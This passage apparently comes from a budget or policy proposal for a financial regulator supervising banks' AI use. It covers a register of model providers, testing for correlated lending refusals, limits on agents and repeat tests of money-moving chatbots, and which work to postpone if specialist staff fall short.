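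Insurers, pension funds and online lenders would get only a copy of the register form and the test cases from this budget. The authority would also have no test for whether many banks' models make the same lending decisions at the same time. The register would show which banks share a provider, but the authority would have to send identical applications to all of them to find out whether they refuse the same borrowers. If fewer specialists arrived than planned, the authority could postpone the AI tools and the reviews of smaller banks, and keep the register, the limits on agents and the repeat tests of chatbots that move money.
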